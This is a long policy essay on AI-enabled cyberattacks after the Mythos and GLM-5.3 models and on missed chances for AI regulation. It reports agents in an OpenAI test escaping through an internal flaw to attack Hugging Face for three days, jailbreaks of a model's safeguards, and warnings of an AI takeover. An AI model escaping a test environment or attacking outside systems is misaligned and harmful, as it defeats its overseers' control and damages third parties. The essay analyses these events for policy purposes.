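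The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it to build a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on another flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so repeating the attacks should now be harder. But none of the companies that ran the model for Epoch AI blocked the work. Ament and colleagues also caution that the Chrome result isn't very reassuring, because a better prompt or a stronger open model might succeed.

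Both browsers now ship updates every week, which would have seemed fast a few years ago. Suppose a developer publishes a fix at a random time and includes it in the next weekly update. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from the fix would finish before the update in five cases out of seven. One who needs 12 hours would do so in 13 out of 14. Users who put off installing the update are exposed for longer.

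The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the public release faster. This is harder for open-source projects, whose volunteers work in public. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update repaired, so closed software is also vulnerable to the same method.

The experiment also complicates the case for Glasswing. Each flaw that a partner finds and patches protects people whose software updates automatically, but attackers may learn from the patch where to look in the systems of a hospital that installs updates once a quarter. A head start on finding flaws therefore does much less good unless organizations also install patches faster.

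### October's disclosures

In late October, people on social media began to talk of "Black October" after five serious problems became public between October 16 and 23. These were the flaws in PHP and Brotli, and problems affecting GitLab, the home media software Plex, and eMudhra, an Indian company whose certificates help browsers confirm that a website is genuine. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, which forced an emergency release. Governments, schools and hospitals in several European countries took websites offline as a precaution, according to a Reuters report cited in Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*.

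Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in disclosed flaws doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. If defenders are using AI to look for flaws, disclosures should go up even if attackers do nothing new. Many people still took the rise in disclosures as the start of the damage that AI safety advocates had predicted.

Two weeks later, Hacktron could confirm only limited damage. Somebody had tried to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the fix. One group later took over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software on Plex servers. Hacktron found no reports that anyone had abused the eMudhra certificates or the newest GitLab flaw.

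Plex fixed its flaws in early August, more than two months before the attacks began. Many users still hadn't installed the fix by then, probably because few people think of a home media server as something they have to maintain. The response to the PHP flaws was quicker. In the first week, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about two-thirds. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had not finished patching, according to data from the security company Wiz.

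Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model caused these attacks. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers behind the firewall attacks, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. When Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target, frontier models did so in hours, while the open models it tried failed. The events of October are therefore better evidence of how many old flaws people can now uncover than of what happens when an open model reaches Mythos Preview's level.

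### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has long opposed restrictions on open models. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case than earlier scares because the risk to computer systems was less hypothetical. By early autumn, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign that much had changed, and Lambert was more confident. Lambert concluded that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

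This was a response to strong predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences.

After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. The damage so far had mostly fallen on companies running large digital services. Lambert also used the Firefox experiment to argue that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to set up a malicious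 website and get people to visit it.

One reply to Lambert is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months on repairs, whereas a leak in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start. They don't claim that this kept the damage limited, but it may have. If it did, the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release isn't evidence that the preparation was unnecessary.

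The reply is plausible for the products of large companies, which fixed many flaws in the spring. It is weaker for open-source software, where Anthropic knew of only a few hundred patches by the time GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.3 may also be less useful to attackers than Mythos Preview would have been, and criminals may need more than a month or two to change how they work.

Researchers could test some of this by running GLM-5.3 against the April and August versions of widely used programs. Suppose it can break 40 out of 100 of the April versions. If it breaks only 10 of the August versions, repairs removed most of the danger that a leak in April would have brought. If it breaks 35, the head start explains little, and Lambert is probably right that other obstacles hold attackers back. The Firefox result, though it covers only one program, hints at the second outcome, because GLM-5.3 could still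 attack the browser after its makers had used Mythos.

Records of real attacks would also help. If attackers keep trying flaws that Glasswing's partners had already repaired, and mostly fail, the head start mattered. Anthropic's ledger will make this easier to check as the company publishes the descriptions behind its fingerprints. Investigators could also compare how attacks changed after August on software the partners had scanned with how they changed on similar software nobody had scanned. If attacks rose only on the unscanned software, that would support the reply to Lambert. If they rose on neither, even after criminals had time to learn the new tools, it would be hard to argue that an earlier release would have been a disaster.

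Lambert's confidence about April seems premature until someone does this work. But the strongest predictions of harm also look less plausible than they did, because an open model with advanced hacking abilities has been public for over three months and the confirmed harm is far from a disaster.

### Hospitals, utilities and everyone else

In June, before most of these results, Ee and Kraprayoon predicted that defenders would waste the time if all they got was access to a model. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which slows the spread without curing anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but too few of its elderly people were vaccinated, and its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA vaccines used elsewhere. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted governments to organise cyber defence in three steps, modelled on Operation Warp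 Speed, America's Covid-19 vaccine programme.

The first is triage, or deciding which defenders to help first. Governments could start with companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers, or with the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity. The second is translation, which means turning a model into the kind of finished tool that Toner wanted for water treatment staff. A water utility can't experiment on its own pumps, so national laboratories could provide simulated control systems to test the tool on. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending over $40 million to build automatic patching tools for hospitals.

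The third step is distribution, which is difficult because many hospitals and utilities have too few technical staff to install such a tool, let alone supervise it. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside these organisations, perhaps through a national service programme. They also want governments to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, because security companies see little profit in small customers with unusual equipment.

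The months since June largely support them. The open-source figures show a shortage of people to confirm and fix flaws, and the shortage grew as models found more. Anthropic's first commitments did little about this, since the company offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as it gave in donations. The $4 million in donations would come to less than $6,000 for each of the 680 projects that had received reports by November. Anthropic has since recognised the problem, and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

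Ee and Kraprayoon also complained that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published a few days before their article, partly addresses this. It announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In October, Anthropic replaced the scheme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

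Two hundred members are still very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic expects will need such tools. But the number understates Glasswing's reach. A hospital writes little of its own software, so it gains more from Microsoft having the model than it would from its own access, provided it installs Microsoft's patches. The hospitals that had to take their websites offline in October needed quick patches and someone to install them much more than they needed access to Mythos.

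Saxe objects to restricting access at all, arguing in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that tight controls make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to invent better defences. They might build the tools that large security vendors have no reason to make for a small water utility, so a programme that admits only big institutions could delay the translation that Ee and Kraprayoon want. If the start-ups and researchers only found more flaws, however, they would lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

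Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, saw little point in arguing about access. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare. Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer expected to keep the ability from attackers. antirez adds that one person inside a frontier company could leak a model that hasn't been through the testing that comes before an open release. After an export-control order shut off two Anthropic models that month, Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that governments can also use access restrictions as political leverage over companies. These are good reasons not to rely on restrictions for long, but a delay of a few months can still help a company that is repairing its products.

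The slowest defenders may not act even with more warning. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* blames the neglect of rare disasters on voters, who reward politicians more for relief than for prevention. It says cybersecurity is even more neglected than pandemics because the field has no tradition of modelling catastrophic risks. Ordinary losses are manageable, so markets give a utility little reason to spend money on preventing an attack that would also harm everyone who depends on the utility. Insurance won't fully make up for this, since Lloyd's of London does not cover severe cyberattacks backed by a state.

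## Whether earlier periods of political attention were wasted

Voters may neglect rare disasters most of the time, but politicians have turned their attention to advanced AI several times since 2023. Some people who followed those episodes closely now say the opportunities were wasted, though they disagree about who wasted them.

A period of political attention isn't necessarily wasted if it ends without a new law. To call it wasted, critics have to show that somebody had the power to act, that a useful action was available at the time, and that it would have changed later events. Governor Newsom could have signed SB 1047 in 2024, for example, but it is much less clear that the bill would have changed the events of 2026.

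### From Bletchley to the midterms

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started the first surge of attention. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including how they would protect the model from theft and what dangerous abilities their tests had found. Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.

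Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, welcomed these steps but pointed out that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

In 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed state Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported two years later. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and his office promised that day to work "swiftly" towards a more adaptable solution (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

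The federal government reversed course in 2025. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January, and Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. In June a panel Newsom appointed after the veto warned that the opportunity to govern AI well "may not remain open indefinitely", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in September. In December Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

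In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in June the Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models offline. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within one week in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and Amodei called for a slowdown. The newsletter AI Central counted more coordinated movement on AI safety in those five days than in the previous twelve months.

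The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole year before, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues (Mowshowitz, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

So politicians have had more than one chance to act. Political attention came back, and the incidents of 2026 made it much stronger. But for defences that take years to build, renewed attention cannot make up for the time lost in between.

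### Thresholds instead of standards

Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, blamed people worried about AI safety. He argued in June that they had spent years on compute thresholds and had produced no standards that a government could adopt. Such standards would specify which tests developers should run, how to run them and which results are good enough, while a threshold only determines whose models to examine.

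The laws that did pass largely support this. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "light-touch" bill that prescribes no specific standards for developers' safety plans. The EU's AI Act requires the biggest developers to reduce systemic risks, but neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies by how much, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. In August 2026, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found no law or proposal anywhere that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

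Achiam is less fair about what advocates were trying to do. Anderljung and Korinek called a compute threshold only a first step, and most of their article is about other things they wanted governments to build. Governments had built some of them by June 2026.

| Proposal in January 2024 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government experts who can test models | AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States |
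| Reports to government on training runs and test results | Federal requirement rescinded; SB 53 requires published plans and reports of some incidents |
| Scrutiny by outside experts | Voluntary in the United States |
| Shared safety standards | Companies write their own |
| Legal power to stop a dangerous release | No American law designed for the purpose |

The companies' own frameworks are a weak substitute for the missing standards. ARI says each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its commitments over two years. SB 53 at least gives the public something to hold a company to. It also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek penalties, and requires the state to consider updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). But when a legislative committee met in August 2026, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was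 unclear whether anyone was complying.

Anderljung and Korinek offered an outline. They wanted companies to commit not to release models with unacceptable risks, and left governments, experts and the public to decide later which risks were unacceptable. No official could have used this outline to approve or reject a particular model. Advocates could have spent the next two years filling in the details, and they would not have needed a legislature's consent to set a voluntary standard.

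It is harder to show that compute thresholds distracted them. The SB 1047 fight was also about audits, legal liability and shutdown controls, and testing was a young field. Politics also discouraged ambition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that copied what companies already did became law. Still, the group Guidelight AI Standards had drafted detailed standards by November 2026, and California's new report cites them with approval, according to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Someone could probably have produced a rougher version a year earlier.

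### The June order

The order against Anthropic gives some idea of how useful a rougher version would have been. On June 2, the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws,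 and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which work for particular requests, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Before the launch, testers including the US government and AISI spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. The government therefore had experts, access and test results, but no public rule for deciding what the results meant.

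A standard could have blocked releases over universal jailbreaks but given companies a week to fix narrow ones. Under that standard, Fable would have stayed online if Anthropic's account is accurate. A stricter standard might have stopped the launch. With either standard, Anthropic and its customers would have known which rules applied before hundreds of millions of people had the model.

The legal basis was also improvised. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* concludes that the order probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power for chips bound for China, but never on anything like this scale. Anderljung and Korinek had worried about this same department's lack of authority.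 Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that there was "no actual policy to criticize".

The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. According to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The administration had meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The result, Rinehart writes, is that companies are trying to satisfy "standards devised in secret".

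The episode also interrupted defensive work, because allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems lost access overnight. A group of security experts organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the administration to reverse the order (Hendrix, in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*).

A ready-made standard might not have prevented any of this. The administration had thrown out Biden's reporting scheme and could have ignored a voluntary standard too, especially given its feud with Anthropic. But its June 2 order also set up a classified process for measuring models, so some officials were looking for a way to measure them that month. Achiam's complaint is strongest here, because advocates could have had a draft ready for when the government was willing to listen, even though they could not have made it listen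 in 2025.

### Who blocked what

Adrien Ecoffet, another AI researcher, was among those who replied to Achiam that the advocates had at least tried and that their opponents had stopped them.

SB 1047 is the obvious evidence on whether earlier political attention was wasted. The bill would have required the leading developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to keep the means to shut the models down, and, from January 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. By September 2026 the company was supporting stronger state laws, including bills it had earlier declined to endorse. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

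Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The attack fell outside SB 53, and a state official testified in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI could therefore decide what outsiders saw. It let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A company would find it much harder to impose such terms on a legally required auditor.

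An audit might not have prevented the attack. According to AI Central, OpenAI had switched off safety systems for the test, and the agents got out through an unknown flaw in its internal software. A good auditor might have objected to running such a test with so little isolation, but would have been unlikely to find the flaw. A shutdown control helps only after someone notices a problem, and the agents spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems. SB 1047 would probably have revealed more about the attack and might have shortened it, but it would not have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3 in August.

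A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by "about two years". That seems about right for auditing. In September 2026, almost exactly two years after vetoing the bill, Newsom signed one law on independent organisations that verify AI safety and another on a register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that he also asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, an idea he had rejected with SB 1047. Two more years of practice would have been useful, because the state now wants to rely on auditors and there are too few of them.

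Wiener and the bill's other supporters have an interest in saying they were right. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two opponents who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local they didn't regret it, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. He may be right, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the two years that followed.

Safety advocates also did some of the blocking. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, but it would also have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it for that reason, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the groups believed that their position would improve over time and that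 later offers would be better.

So far they have been right. Trahan's November revision would leave stricter state laws in force, and the next Congress looks friendlier to regulation. Leicht, who liked the draft, admits it was very unlikely to pass anyway. But there is still no federal law, and CAISI still lacks the money the draft would have authorised. If AI progress speeds up in 2027 as much as some researchers expect, waiting will have done more harm than it appeared to in June.

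Ecoffet's reply is therefore a good defence of what the advocates did in 2024. It explains why California had no mandatory audits in 2026, but Newsom's veto didn't prevent anyone from preparing a standard, so the reply doesn't explain why nobody had one ready.

### The warnings about biology

A different criticism is that governments could have prepared for AI-enabled attacks without regulating AI companies at all. In 2025, Toner wrote that the period for preparing against biological misuse had already begun, and most of the measures she called for were ordinary public health work.

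Others also saw the danger. In June 2025 Newsom's panel noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on one test. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. He told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, that it was up to governments to act next.

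DNA screening shows how much governments could have done with powers they already had. Biden's 2023 order called for screening standards, and Toner wanted to build on them. The White House rule requiring federally funded laboratories to buy from certified suppliers takes full effect only in October 2027, four years after Biden's order and more than two after Toner's article. Officials needed some of that time to work out the technical details, but they needed Congress only to cover privately funded orders.

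No mass-casualty attack with an AI-assisted pathogen has yet followed the delay, but the delay has left people exposed for longer. The lost months will matter a great deal if a capable open model makes such an attack practical in early 2027, but they may not matter at all if that takes until 2029.

Mythos gave governments an easier problem. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggested that defenders of important software might have needed only a few weeks' lead. That estimate was too hopeful, given how many reported flaws still had no known patch in November. But the need for more time strengthens the paper's main point, because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer than software repairs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins wanted the government to hire technical staff and prepare tests for open models in July, without waiting for Congress.

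They also feared that improvised crackdowns would make companies secretive. Developers have no general federal duty to report a dangerous biological ability they find in a model. After watching Anthropic lose two products over a disputed jailbreak, a developer's executives might not report one, and defenders would get no early warning. The June order may therefore have harmed future preparation more than the 18 days suggest.

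This is the strongest of the three criticisms. Governments had the authority to act, the measures were known, and most would have been useful whoever turned out to be right about AI. The main uncertainty is whether the harm will come before the defences are ready.

### The claim that only months remain

People are again warning that time is short. Lehane, writing for OpenAI in September, said the window for action was closing and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Wiblin gives a more specific deadline, arguing that measures to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do essentially all the work of designing their successors, have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.

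This rests on evidence that such a process could start by the summer of 2027. After METR reported in November on how fast AI research was accelerating, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks many people changed their forecasts too much, and he advises readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029 as well.

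The warnings made since 2023 were too gloomy about politics, because attention returned, but their predictions about AI have held up well. Someone who has heard them might discount the new warning. This time, though, if AI does start to improve itself quickly, politicians may get no further period of attention in which they can still change the outcome, so Wiblin's deadline is worth planning for even at modest odds.

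California has the most developed plan. Its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 16, with advice from four outside experts. The state would set minimum safety standards for large developers and license independent evaluators to check compliance. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state might also assign evaluators to companies, so that evaluators would not have to please a company to get hired. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. They would also tell the state how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap it.

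The state could also order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. It would have to choose the least restrictive effective measure, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect before a judge reviewed it. A mistaken order could still do damage, but the company would know the grounds and could contest them, so it would be better placed to respond than Anthropic was in June.

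None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and when a law takes effect depends on how legislators pass it, as Wiblin explains.

| Route | Votes needed in each house | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Special session | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds | On signing |

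The ordinary legislative route would miss even the nine-month deadline by several months. A law passed in a special session that ended in March would take effect around the end of June, but California would still have to write the standards and license the evaluators. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency bill if almost all of them agreed, though perhaps only in a weaker form. Companies might then sue on free-speech grounds, or argue that the state is regulating beyond its borders.

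The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin noticed that Becerra's response did not mention the cap on automated research, the part Wiblin cares about most.

Congress will probably be slower. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Voting together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with popular measures, such as requiring companies to protect model weights from theft, and attaching money for CAISI to budget bills that a president can hardly refuse. Committees could also question company staff under oath, for instance about unpublished safety tests.

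He also advises writing good bills now for use after the next shocking incident, when legislators might be 10 or 100 times more willing to act. Here he comes close to accepting Achiam's criticism. After Mythos, officials turned to whatever ideas were available, including a proposal to approve AI models the way regulators approve drugs. Legislators who are angrier and know less about AI than those officials could do worse unless someone gives them a workable text.

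### How to tell whether the time was used well

A better measure than the number of new laws is how the rules that exist by the end of 2027 would have applied to the events of 2026. SB 53 was a new law, but the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it.

In a case like the June order, officials who hear of a jailbreak in a popular model should be able to look up whether it is serious enough to justify a shutdown, and the company should be able to find out the reason and appeal. If there is another escape from a test environment, the state should learn of it within days, and an evaluator the company did not choose should be able to ask what staff knew and when. If a developer reports that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen, DNA suppliers should already be refusing suspicious orders from private customers as well as from federally funded laboratories, and governments should have protective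 equipment in storage. If a new model has a new hacking ability, small utilities and hospitals should have someone to install the patches.

A government that could answer yes to most of these questions would have used the period well even if 2027 was uneventful. The cap on automated research is harder to judge. Leaving it out could miss the most important danger if recursive self-improvement is close, but including it might slow useful work for little benefit if recursive self-improvement is years away. Mowshowitz expects critics to treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the warnings were foolish.

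The proposed quarterly reports on computing power would help settle that argument. But if the law took effect at the end of June, the first report might not arrive until the autumn, after Wiblin's deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want more outside oversight, and they could start publishing the figures in January without waiting for a law.
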